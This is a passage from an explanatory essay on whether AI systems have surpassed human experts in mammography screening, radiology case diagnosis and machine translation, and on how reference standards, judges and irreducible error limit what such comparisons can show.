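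*Sensitivity* is the share of cancers that a reader catches, and *specificity* is the share of healthy women the reader clears. A *recall* is a decision to call a woman back for more tests. Any reader can raise sensitivity by recalling more women, so neither figure means much without the other.

### Computer-aided detection

The early software, known as *computer-aided detection* (CAD), marked suspicious spots for a radiologist to check. US regulators approved the first CAD product for mammography in 1998. According to *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* (Mun, Wong and colleagues, 2021), fewer than 5% of mammography services adopted it at first. Use grew quickly once Medicare, the US public insurer, agreed to pay more for mammograms read with CAD. *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* (Watanabe, Lim and colleagues, 2019) reports that radiologists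 came to use CAD for more than 70% of US screening examinations.

Large studies found no benefit from CAD. In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues reported that radiologists became less accurate overall after their clinics installed it. A 2015 study of 271 radiologists and 323,973 women also found no gain in accuracy. According to Watanabe and colleagues, the study found that radiologists using CAD were less sensitive, with an odds ratio of 0.53. At that ratio, a radiologist who caught 85% of cancers without CAD would catch about 75% with it. The confidence interval ran from 0.29 to 0.97, so the evidence that CAD did harm is much weaker than the evidence that it didn't help.

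CAD relied on engineers' handwritten descriptions of suspicious spots, such as a cluster of bright specks or a mass with lines radiating from it, and plenty of healthy tissue fits these descriptions. False marks are a serious problem in screening because US screening finds only about five cancers per 1,000 examinations. If the software put one false mark on each healthy woman's images, a radiologist would see nearly 1,000 false marks for every five cancers and would soon learn to dismiss them.

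Radiologists also dismiss the software's correct marks. Watanabe and colleagues gave seven radiologists 90 mammograms on which readers using an older CAD product had missed a cancer, mixed with 32 normal ones. Newer deep-learning software raised their average detection rate for these cancers from 51% to 62%, but each radiologist overruled it on about 17 cancers that it had marked correctly. The software's maker paid for the study, and the cases were ones where the old product had failed, so the gain in ordinary screening would probably be smaller.

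### Deep learning reached the typical reader

A deep learning network finds its own features in labelled images. For mammograms, the labels can come from biopsies and years of follow-up, so the network learns from outcomes and need not be limited by radiologists' accuracy. The first systems still performed near the level of radiologists.

Ridley's news report *JNCI*, named after the journal that published the research, describes a 2019 comparison of one such system, Transpara, with 101 radiologists. The study tested the AI alone on 2,652 examinations, 653 of which showed cancer. It measured performance by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case. Transpara scored 0.84 and the radiologists averaged 0.81. Transpara scored higher than 61% of the radiologists, but lower than the best radiologists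 in all nine sets of images.

Other results from the period were less favourable. Mun and colleagues describe an open contest in which 126 teams from 44 countries trained systems on about 300,000 mammograms, and none outperformed the radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* reports on a German system that on its own caught 84.6% of cancers, compared with 87.2% for the average radiologist. When the system handled only the cases it was confident about and left the rest to radiologists, together they caught 89.8%. AuntMinnie's *AI finds cancer on mammography but falls short of double reading* covers a Swedish study in which AI did worse than two radiologists reading the same images, a harder standard to meet than a single radiologist.

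How AI compares with radiologists depends partly on the test setting. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, summarises a review of sixteen studies. AI had a higher AUC than radiologists who read mammograms for a study (0.87 versus 0.81), but was about equal to them when compared with their decisions in real screening. Radiologists may do worse in a study because the images include far more cancers than usual, earlier mammograms are often missing, and their decisions have no consequences. Outperforming radiologists in a study is therefore weaker evidence of AI's ability than outperforming them in everyday practice.

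### Who reads the images in the 2026 studies?

Four large mammography studies published in 2026 tested different combinations of people and machines. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues tested AI alone on past British mammograms (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). Warren, Venton and colleagues used the same AI in place of one of two human readers (*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported on MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Esperanza Elías-Cabot led a Spanish trial (*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*).

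| Study | Who read the images | Cancers caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues | AI alone, against one human reader | 54.1% against 43.7% | Specificity 94.3% against 95.2% |
| Warren and colleagues | AI, one human reader and human arbiters, against an all-human team | 49.2% against 48.0% | Specificity 96.8% against 96.5% |
| Gommers and colleagues | Radiologists with AI, against two radiologists | 80.5% against 73.8% | Specificity 98.5% in both groups |
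| *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* | AI alone on low-risk images and radiologists with AI on the rest, against two radiologists | 7.3 against 6.3 per 1,000 women | 14.8% more recalls |

The percentages in different rows are not comparable. The two British studies counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including those found at the next screening three years later. Many of these were small or absent at the time of the original mammogram, so even good readers score about 50%.

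Kelly and colleagues provide the best evidence that AI alone has passed the typical reader. Google's system reread the mammograms of 115,973 women from five screening services. Per 1,000 women, it recalled about ten more than the first human reader and caught 1.8 more cancers. It caught roughly one more cancer for every six extra recalls, compared with one for every seven recalls by the human reader, so the higher recall rate alone doesn't explain the extra cancers.

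This result has limits. Many of the researchers work for Google. Recalling a woman with cancer counted as correct even if the system had marked the wrong place. It recalled a quarter of the women who later had an *interval cancer*, one diagnosed between screenings after an all-clear, but marked the exact lesion in only 58% of those cases. It caught more cancers than the human team did in its final decisions, but it recalled 6.5% of women, compared with the team's 4.0%. The result itself is a comparison with the first reader of each mammogram, so it can't show how the system would do against the best readers.

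MASAI tested AI with radiologists in a trial of almost 106,000 women. A later version of Transpara marked suspicious areas and sent each examination to one or two radiologists depending on the risk. Sensitivity, measured as cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers, was 80.5% with AI and about 74% without it. Interval cancers fell from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. If interval cancers had fallen but screening had found no extra cancers, sensitivity would have been only about 76%. Most of the rise therefore comes from the extra cancers, some of which might have grown too slowly to cause harm.

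Other national programmes have had similar results with AI and radiologists together. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study of 463,094 women, reports detection of 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. The study was not randomised, and examinations were grouped by whether their radiologists had used the AI. In Scotland, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that AI support helped find 11 cancers among 10,889 women, in addition to the 106 found by routine screening.

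The Spanish trial comes closer to testing AI alone, because the software cleared low-risk examinations without a radiologist looking at them. The trial put each of 31,301 women's examinations through both the AI-supported process and ordinary double reading. The AI process found 15.2% more cancers and cut radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5% of women, almost the same proportional increase as in cancers found. The trial failed its test for keeping recalls at an acceptable level. The extra cancers came from ordinary mammograms, while detection stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which builds up a three-dimensional image.

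### What a reference standard allows a machine to show

Warren and colleagues' results show how the choice of reference standard can hide a machine's advantage. Pairs of arbiters settled disagreements between the readers, and at one of the two centres they also reviewed cases that both readers wanted to recall. The table gives the share of cancers that at least one reader flagged and the share that the arbiters then let through.

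| When doctors found the cancer | Cancers | Flagged by two people | Flagged by one person or AI | Recalled by the all-human team | Recalled by the team with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At that screening | 352 | 100% | 99.1% | 92.6% | 92.3% |
| Before the next screening | 136 | 15.4% | 32.4% | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| At the next screening | 235 | 12.8% | 34.0% | 5.5% | 8.1% |
| All | 723 | 55.7% | 65.4% | 48.0% | 49.2% |

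The human readers flagged 100% of the cancers found at that screening because a cancer only entered that group if one of them had flagged it. A study that counted only those cancers could never show a machine catching more than the human readers. Waiting three years reveals the cancers that people missed, and the AI leads once those are counted. Researchers quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) make the same point about false alarms, saying that a recall that looks mistaken because no radiologist agreed with it may prove justified after longer follow-up.

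The arbiters removed most of the AI's lead. They overruled it on 93 women who did have cancer, 80 of whom were diagnosed only later. If the arbiters' opinion had been the reference standard, all 93 would have counted as false alarms. The arbiters did have some reason to overrule the AI. Of the 84 cases in which experts had marked the cancer's position, the AI missed that position in 36 and marked the cancer and nothing else in only 24. The arbiters also had to dismiss many real false alarms, which raised the specificity of the team with AI from 88.2% to 96.8%.

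Many kinds of scan have no biopsy or follow-up to confirm the diagnosis. Koh, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging*, note that researchers generally use the judgement of expert radiologists as the standard for testing AI. A machine tested this way can outscore a single radiologist, but it can't outscore the panel whose judgement is the standard.

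*Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) measured how reliable such panels are. Two separate panels, each of three radiologists, read 1,100 chest X-rays from Indian hospitals. The radiologists first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements anonymously online. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is about 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

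| Finding | Two single readers | Two majority votes | Two panels after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Cloudy patch in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Air around the lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

When two panels disagree about an image, at least one must be wrong, and no system can match both. In one case of suspected air around the lung, the two panels discussed the same X-ray and reached opposite conclusions. But when one radiologist had spotted a fracture, the others almost always accepted it once they knew where to look. A system that found a fracture missed by two of the three radiologists would therefore be marked wrong if the standard was their majority vote, but right if it was their conclusion after discussion. For nodules, discussion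 didn't help, and testing against either standard would be a poor way to tell which of two good systems was better.

Google's work on diabetic retinopathy went through the same stages. In 2016 Varun Gulshan and colleagues found that their system matched eye specialists when the majority vote of at least seven ophthalmologists was taken as the correct answer. Two years later Jonathan Krause and colleagues had retinal specialists discuss each disputed image until they agreed. By this standard, the majority vote had missed disease, often tiny bulges in the blood vessels. The system improved when the team tuned it on a small set of these carefully graded images, although most of its training labels were as noisy as before.

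Melody Guan and colleagues (2017) got more out of the noisy labels by training a network to predict each doctor's grade separately, then learning how much weight to give each prediction. This worked better than training on the doctors' averaged grades. If two careless graders often outvote a careful one, a network trained on the vote learns the careless graders' mistakes, but a network that models each grader separately can learn to rely on the careful one.

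### General-purpose models on difficult cases

General-purpose models such as chatbots have moved from far below radiologists' level to just below it in about a year. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) showed people and models 50 hard-to-diagnose X-ray, CT and MRI images and asked for a single diagnosis for each. An exact answer earned one point and a partly correct one earned half. Four qualified radiologists averaged 83%, four trainees 45% and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, 30%.

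Two months later, in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, the same group reported that Google's new model scored 51% on the same images through its web interface. With more thinking time, it averaged 57% over three runs, which ranged from 52% to 60%.

The team's choice of cases favours radiologists. Two radiologists picked the images and kept only diagnoses that both had seen in the previous five years and that could be made from the image alone. Cases that radiologists can't diagnose would seldom pass this filter, so the test could miss a model's ability to diagnose them. Tests of this kind also vary in difficulty. Morton reports in *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day* that the best general-purpose model matched expert radiologists on a set of exam-style case questions in 2025.

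The second version, released in 2026, has 200 cases and also measures whether readers know when they are unsure. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points. The best of the 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro led the models and was almost level with the radiologists.

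The difference comes from the scoring. A confident right answer gains full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. With 200 cases and a maximum score of 2,000, full points must be 10 per case. Suppose two readers each get 120 cases right with full confidence. The first is confidently wrong on the other 80 and scores 1,200 − 800 = 400. The second says "I don't know" on 40 of those and is confidently wrong on 40, so it scores 1,200 − 400 = 800, twice as much with the same accuracy. The remaining gap between radiologists and the best models is therefore largely in how well their confidence matches whether they are right.

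Several models, especially those built for medicine, would have scored much higher if they had declined to answer more often. Companies have since released stronger general-purpose models, so the scores are best read as a minimum for what AI could do by the end of 2026.

### Which explanation fits?

Progress stalled in the CAD years because the method was wrong. Hand-written features produced too many false marks, wider use brought no improvement, and progress resumed when deep learning arrived. The wrong method explains less about the years since 2019, when deep learning systems first matched typical readers and then passed them.

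Poor labels are a good explanation for why AI stayed near radiologists' level on chest X-rays, but not on mammograms. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* (Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat, 2021) describes how developers often use software to extract labels from radiologists' written reports. Radiologists leave out findings that don't matter to the patient's immediate care, so a network trained on these labels learns that some visible abnormalities are absent. Mammography systems can learn from biopsy results, yet they also spent years near the human level.

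Part of the reason is that AI systems had less information than radiologists. Google's system was given only the current mammogram, while radiologists could compare it with earlier ones. At women's first screening, when there are no earlier images, the system recalled 7.1% of women and the first human reader 11.8%, and the system found at least as many cancers. At later screenings, it recalled more women than the human readers did. Of the 93 women with cancer whom arbiters wrongly cleared, three quarters had earlier images, and the arbiters said these had changed their decision in about two thirds of those cases. Giving the system earlier images might help it more than a better network would, though in those cases the images contributed to the arbiters' mistakes.

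Some cancers may leave no sign in early mammograms. Watanabe and colleagues studied 317 women with breast cancer who had earlier mammograms. For 56% of the women, two radiologists who knew where the cancer later appeared could find no sign of it in the earlier images. This limits how early people can detect cancer from a mammogram. A machine might detect signs that people can't, but it is unlikely to find all of these cancers.

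Rare conditions slow progress because they provide few examples for training. At eight cancers per 1,000 examinations, a million mammograms contain only about 8,000 cancers, and many other diseases are far rarer. Breast screening is also an unusually narrow task. Mun and colleagues point out that a radiology department may carry out more than 50 types of examination in a day. A specialised system usually handles one. General-purpose models avoid this problem by learning from many fields at once, which may be why they improved quickly on varied cases.

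Differences between hospitals can make a good system look bad. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system at 12 London sites in 2023 and 2024, without letting it affect anyone's care. It recalled 11.3% of women in one service and 12.3% in the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team had set the recall threshold using images from about 2016, and the clinics had since changed their machines. But the system still ranked women correctly by risk, with an AUC of 0.98 on both the old and the new images when the researchers used the same definition of cancer. A higher threshold reduced recalls to 6.7% and 10%.

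Kulkarni and colleagues cite a pneumonia detector that learned to tell which of two hospitals an X-ray came from, because pneumonia was more common at one of them. That shortcut would be useless at a third hospital. In Thailand, Google tried its retinopathy system at 11 clinics, and Mun and colleagues report that the project stopped mainly because of persistent problems with photo quality. Both cases show a gap between a system's laboratory score and its performance in practice. A radiologist's performance would probably drop much less between the same hospitals.

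Regulation and payment determine how much doctors use AI, but they can't explain its accuracy on stored images. CAD spread because Medicare paid for it, although it didn't help. The British screening programme requires two human readers, although *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* estimates that replacing both with AI would be the most cost-effective option and save the health service about £26 million a year. Such rules also affect the evidence, because a trial in a working clinic normally has to keep radiologists in charge and so measures people and AI together. Studies of past images are the main source of evidence on how well AI performs alone.

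## Has machine translation passed professional translators, and could we tell?

No later event shows which of two translations was better, whereas mammography researchers can eventually find out who had cancer. Translations have to be judged against someone's opinion or another person's translation, and a weak standard can hide a lead by either machines or humans. Machine translations outscored commissioned human ones in several language pairs in 2024 and 2025, but human translators came first again in 2026, under different rules.

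### The 2018 claim of parity

In March 2018 Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. They had asked bilingual crowd workers to score translated sentences one at a time, from 0 to 100. The system's average score was statistically indistinguishable from that of professional translations.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk replied later that year, after showing the same material to professional translators. On single sentences, the professionals judged the machine's version more accurate 50% of the time and the human one 41% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. When they compared whole articles, they judged the human version more accurate 52% of the time and the machine's 37%. They also found the human versions more fluent.

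Scoring by the sentence hid the gap because some errors only show up across sentences. Chinese often leaves out the subject, so a translator has to supply "he" or "she" from the context. Suppose a system translates ten sentences about one woman and writes "he" in three of them. Each sentence reads well alone, so a rater who sees only that sentence has no reason to mark it down, but anyone reading the whole article will notice the three mistakes. The same happens when a system translates a company's name two different ways.

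Toral, Castilho and colleagues found another flaw in 2018. About half of the Chinese test texts were translations of English articles. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which makes it easier to translate again. On texts first written in Chinese, the human translations were better than the machine's. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between the two than non-experts did.

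### How can a test score a translation?

The oldest automatic measures count the words, phrases or letter sequences that a translation shares with a human reference. Suppose the original says that a minister resigned on Thursday, but the human translator wrote "The minister resigned on Tuesday after the vote". A simple count of shared words would treat three machine translations like this:

| Machine translation | Words shared with the reference | Correct day? |
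|---|---|---|
| The minister resigned on Tuesday after the vote | 8 of 8 | No |
| The minister resigned on Thursday after the vote | 7 of 8 | Yes |
| On Thursday, after the vote, the minister stepped down | 6 of 9 | Yes |

When translations are scored by their similarity to a human reference translation, the reference itself gets full marks and every departure from it loses points, even one that corrects a mistake. A system that surpassed the human translator would therefore appear stuck below human level. Adding more references reduces the penalty for rewording, but not the penalty for correcting an error that all the translators made.

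*Trained metrics* are neural networks trained on people's ratings of past translations to predict the rating of a new one. They can recognise a correct paraphrase, and some use only the original and the translation. In principle, these can rate a machine's translation above a person's.

In practice, these metrics are least reliable among the best translations. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them with human scores on 1,409 paragraphs, using only the translations that people had rated highest. The correlations were 0.50, 0.17 and 0.07. Correlations inevitably drop somewhat when all the translations are good, but two of the metrics were close to useless for telling very good translations from excellent ones.

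The same team used trained metrics to choose the best of up to 26 machine translations for each of 3,277 documents. About 145 of the chosen translations were in the wrong language. Of 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. The metrics had given high scores to fluent text that the intended reader might not understand.

People can also mark the individual errors in a translation. Under MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), annotators highlight each error and classify it. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) gives the usual penalties as 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error and 0.1 for a punctuation slip. A translation with two major and three minor errors therefore loses 13 points. In the simpler ESA (Error Span Annotation), annotators mark errors as major or minor and then give the passage a score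 from 0 to 100. Neither scheme needs a reference translation, so annotators can score human translations the same way they score machine output.

### Human translators in the yearly contest

The Conference on Machine Translation, known as WMT, runs the field's main contest. For some language pairs, the organisers include human translations among the entries, and the annotators mark errors in those too. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, collected the results from three years of MQM scoring:

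| Year | Languages | Rank of the human translation | Passages in it with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English to German | 1st and 3rd of 16 | 30.3% |
| 2022 | English to Russian | 1st of 16 | 40.5% |
| 2022 | English to Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86.2% |
| 2023 | English to German | 1st of 13 | 58.9% |
| 2023 | Hebrew to English | 1st of 13 | 30.2% |
| 2023 | Chinese to English | 12th of 16 | 86.7% |
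| 2024 | English to German | 6th and 9th of 19 | 41.9% |
| 2024 | English to Spanish | 8th of 15 | 18.6% |
| 2024 | Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 31.8% |

A human translation came first in five of six contests in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. The language pairs changed from year to year, which may explain part of the shift. But in English to German, the only pair in all three years, the best human translation fell from first to sixth.

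The error rates in the last column are a poor guide to whether machines were better. The 2022 Chinese translation had errors in 86% of its passages and still ranked first, while the 2024 Spanish translation had errors in only 19% and ranked eighth. Annotators also went over the 2022 Chinese texts three times, which would turn up more errors than a single reading.

Where the contest had two human translations of the same texts, they finished up to three places apart. A "human reference" is one commissioned translation, so its rank depends on the translator. Of the four bars for human level, it represents the typical professional. None of these contests shows how a system compares with the best translators.

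Errors in the references also distort automatic scores. Kim and colleagues replaced the names in some reference translations with other names and rescored the same machine translations. About a quarter of the time, the two most robust trained metrics gave a higher score with the falsified reference than with the original. Among nine systems, such errors reversed the order of up to eight of the 36 pairs.

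The 2025 contest was larger and harder. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers picked difficult texts, all first written in the source language, and used whole documents. Professional annotators judged 15 language pairs. In only six was the human translation in the top cluster, the group that the judges could not reliably separate from the best entry. In the other nine, at least one system beat the human translation by more than chance would explain. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall.

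That contest also showed how far automatic rankings can mislead. A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT led the automatic ranking in all but one language pair, yet human judges placed it considerably lower than the best systems. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) had warned of a bias towards systems that use re-ranking. Such a system generates many translations of a text and submits the one that a metric scores highest. If a similar metric then ranks the contestants, the system also gets credit for translations that both metrics wrongly score highly. The organisers decided not to publish an automatic ranking in 2026.

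### Why did people come first again in 2026?

Human translations made from scratch had the highest average score in the 2026 contest, whether averaged over passages or documents, according to Kanojia and colleagues' recalculation from the published judgements. Only six of the 16 language pairs they studied had any human translation, so the contest could not test whether machines had passed people in the other ten. The ranking may also depend partly on which language pairs each entrant was judged on, since many systems took part in more than six.

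The contest also included *post-edited* translations, in which a person corrects a machine's draft. These ranked eighth when the team averaged over passages and second when it averaged over documents. The ranks differ because people did especially well on spoken texts, which count for much more in an average over documents. Annotators scored each spoken recording as a single passage, whereas a software document could contain 37 passages.

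Kanojia and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison between human translations and those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest systems. Gemini averaged about 83 out of 100 overall and 79 on spoken texts, while human translations from scratch averaged about 84 and 83. The two sets of figures cover different languages, so the one-point gap overall means little. Gemini's drop on spoken texts is more informative, because the human scores barely fell. Contestants received the original video and an automatic transcript that contained errors, so a system that relied on the transcript had worse information than a person who listened to the recording.

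A change in the test probably explains the reversal, since it would be odd for people to become much better than machines in a year when the machines improved. WMT's *Eleventh Conference on Machine Translation* (2026) announced a new brief for the human translators and extra instructions for each text, such as a required tone or a list of terms to use. It also announced contrastive judging, in which annotators see several versions of a text together. Any of these changes could have helped the human entries. Nobody has rerun the 2025 contest under the 2026 rules to see how much of the reversal they explain.

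### A test made of failures

Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) built the Last Translation Benchmark from texts that leading systems get wrong. It has 3,456 examples in 109 languages, collected between May and September 2026. Most are short, and the average length is 19 words. In one, the task is to translate "Come si dice formaggio in inglese?" into English. Most models produced "How do you say cheese in English?", which already contains the answer. A correct translation keeps "formaggio" in Italian.

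Each example went through these steps:

1. A contributor wrote or found a text and supplied a correct translation.
2. Up to ten models translated the text, and the contributor looked for mistakes they had in common.
3. The contributor wrote one or more rules that a good translation must satisfy, such as "formaggio must stay as is".
4. An AI model checked every translation against the rules. The example qualified only if all but two of the ten models failed and the human translation passed.
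5. A second contributor, fluent in the languages, checked that the example was fair and that an expert could have passed.

The main results come from 911 of the examples, which the team chose partly for their difficulty. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied all the rules on about 42% of them, compared with about 32% for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 99% for the human translations.

These percentages do not measure how often machines mistranslate ordinary text. If at most two of ten models pass each example, the ten cannot average more than 20%, even if each translates 99 out of 100 ordinary sentences perfectly. The human score was close to 100% by design, because the benchmark excluded examples whose human translation failed. Zouhar and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test for this reason.

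The selection does not fully explain the low scores. Contributors never saw 19 of the 29 models in the results, and the best of those passed only about 19%, so different models tend to fail on the same texts. Contributors needed about ten attempts on average to produce a valid example, so people trying to defeat the models could do it fairly quickly. Companies have since released stronger models, which probably score higher.

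### Models that can translate but don't notice the problem

Zouhar and colleagues also gave models the checking rules before they translated, and the average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%. The models mostly had the vocabulary and grammar they needed, but without the rules they did not identify what was difficult about the text.

Some of that rise occurred because the rules contained the answer. A model told that "babka" means a pastry no longer has to work it out from the context. To see whether models could find the difficulty themselves, the team asked them to write their own rules before translating. The pass rate then rose only to 13%; a model that hasn't recognised a pun cannot write a rule to preserve it.

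The human score of 99% is best compared with the models' 90%, because the person who wrote the reference translation also wrote the rules. Nobody measured how well professional translators would do on the examples without warning. They would probably beat 42%, since the reviewers thought an expert could pass each one, but they might miss some of the traps.

The rules also affected human judges. The team asked 22 people, fluent in both languages, to score translations of 317 examples before and after seeing the rules:

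| Translation | Average score without the rules | Average score with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| Google Translate | 39.4 | 27.7 |

The gap between the human translations and Gemini's grew from 4 points to 23. Without the rules, fluent readers missed much of what was wrong or thought it unimportant. Suggestion may explain part of the change, because each rule describes something the human translation got right and most machines got wrong. The judges could disagree with the rules, but they had no matching list of faults in the human translations.

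AI judges did worse than people at this task. Six models scored the translations without seeing the rules, and all six rated Gemini's work above the human translations. A model that misses the trap when translating is likely to miss it when judging too. Given the rules, even models that had failed to translate the texts could check the answers fairly consistently.

### Judging takes as much skill as translating

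Many people who judge translations miss most of the errors. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, had professional linguists mark the errors in 600 translations from English into Russian. They then counted how many of those errors other judges found:

| Judge | Errors found | Serious errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Another professional linguist | 47% | 65% |
| Fluent speakers without translation training, comparing two versions | 39% | 56% |
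| The same kind of judges, seeing one version at a time | 32% | 50% |
| Annotators from the WMT contest | 12% | 27% |
| ORBIT-MC, a combination of AI models | 60% | 82% |

If a human translation contains four errors and a machine's contains eight, a judge who finds 12% of errors will mark, on average, about half an error in the first and one in the second. The two will look almost equally good. Weak judging would hide a machine's lead over people in the same way. The contest's annotators worked under different instructions, which may partly explain why they found so few errors. Even the experts found fewer than half of each other's errors, so their marks are an imperfect standard too.

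The untrained judges found about a quarter more errors when they compared two versions than when they saw one at a time. The 2026 contest's switch to contrastive judging may therefore have exposed differences that earlier contests missed.

ORBIT-MC found more of the errors that experts had marked than another expert did. It agreed with the experts about which of two translations was better 69% of the time, compared with 75% for another expert. Popov and colleagues work at Yandex, which develops translation systems. They refined their method on these same translations, so it may do less well on new ones.

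Judges also disagree about scores. In Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026), ten annotators with degrees or training in English scored 651 translations between Chinese and English. Their scores for the same translation had a standard deviation of about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Experts revised these scores to produce a reference standard, which should have made it easier for the annotators to agree with it. But when the annotators compared two translations of a text, they matched the experts' preference only 55% of the time on average.

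Random disagreement of this kind averages out over many texts, though errors that judges share do not. With a standard deviation of 16 points and two systems each scored once on 1,000 passages, the standard error of the difference between their average scores is 16 × √(2 / 1,000), or about 0.7 points. A contest of that size can therefore detect a two-point lead even with erratic judges.

Translations become harder to judge as they improve, because most of the remaining errors are small. Almaghout and colleagues measured agreement between annotators on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.45 for major errors, 0.33 for minor errors, and only 0.10 for identifying passages with no errors. Comparing two nearly perfect translations depends on judging minor errors and error-free passages, where annotators agreed least. The same problem affects research whose quality only experts can assess.

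### Which languages and texts still defeat the systems?

Scores in widely used languages are flat mostly because of limits in the tests. In Tencent's comparison, seven leading models scored between 94.6 and 96.8 out of 100 when translating between English and about 30 other languages. Such close scores are expected when models approach the limit of what a test can measure. Harder examples in the Last Translation Benchmark spread the models out again, which supports this explanation. On ordinary written text in these languages, the best systems are probably at least as good as a typical commissioned translation. The 2024 and 2025 contests support that view, but the 2026 result shows that a change in judging can easily reverse a small lead.

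The same seven models scored between 71.4 and 92.2 when translating between Mandarin and Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian, Kazakh or Cantonese. AI models did the scoring, including one of the seven, so small differences between the leaders mean little, but a gap of 20 points is too large to dismiss. The weaker models have real faults in translating these languages, which a better test would still show.

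Low scores in less common languages can rise quickly when developers work on them. Tencent's previous model covered 38 languages, and an AI judge gave it 67.8 for translation between English and 64 others. Its successor, which covers all 102, scored 92.7. Lack of training effort explains the earlier score better than a limit near the human level does, although we can't tell from an AI judge's score whether the new translations are as good as a professional's.

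Spoken recordings, jokes, slang and cultural references also cause failures that careful judges can see. The Last Translation Benchmark's examples include a Korean shopkeeper who politely calls an elderly customer "grandmother" and a French teenager who calls their crush "bread". The systems themselves fall short here, but nobody has measured how often such problems come up in everyday work. The frequency may range from several a page in subtitles to hardly any in software manuals.

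Machine translation of literature remains largely untested at a high level. Kocmi and colleagues found that literary texts were the easiest part of the 2025 contest, but the English material was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan-fiction site. A comparison with the best literary translators would need harder books, several human translations of each, and judges skilled enough to tell the translations apart.

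## When is the limit in the task itself?

No judge or training method can predict an event that the available information doesn't determine. Translation is different, because better judges can tell which of two translations is better. In prediction, some error will always remain, and if people and machines both get close to that minimum, they will perform about equally well however much the machines improve.

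### A perfect forecaster who is often wrong

Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and nobody can learn anything more about when it will happen. The best yes-or-no prediction is always "yes", which is right 70% of the time.

Forecasters usually give probabilities instead, and the standard way to score them is the *Brier score*. This is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% has an expected score of

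0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

Every other forecast does worse:

| Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.22 |
| 100% | 0.30 |

If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first part is the irreducible error. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) calls the second part *learning error*, and it is the only part that better training can remove. If the true probability is 70%, a person and a machine that both forecast 70% have the same expected score, 0.21, and neither can improve on it.

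Irreducible error depends on what the forecaster can know. Suppose a new clue divides these cases into two equal groups, one where the event happens 95% of the time and one where it happens 45% of the time. The best possible Brier score drops to about 0.15, and the best yes-or-no accuracy rises to 75%. If adding relevant information improves predictions but using a better method doesn't, the limit is probably the available information.

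### Who will reoffend?

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that crowd workers predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a widely used risk-scoring tool. They gave each of 400 people short descriptions of 50 real defendants and asked which defendants would commit another crime within two years. The crowd workers were right 62% of the time, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time.

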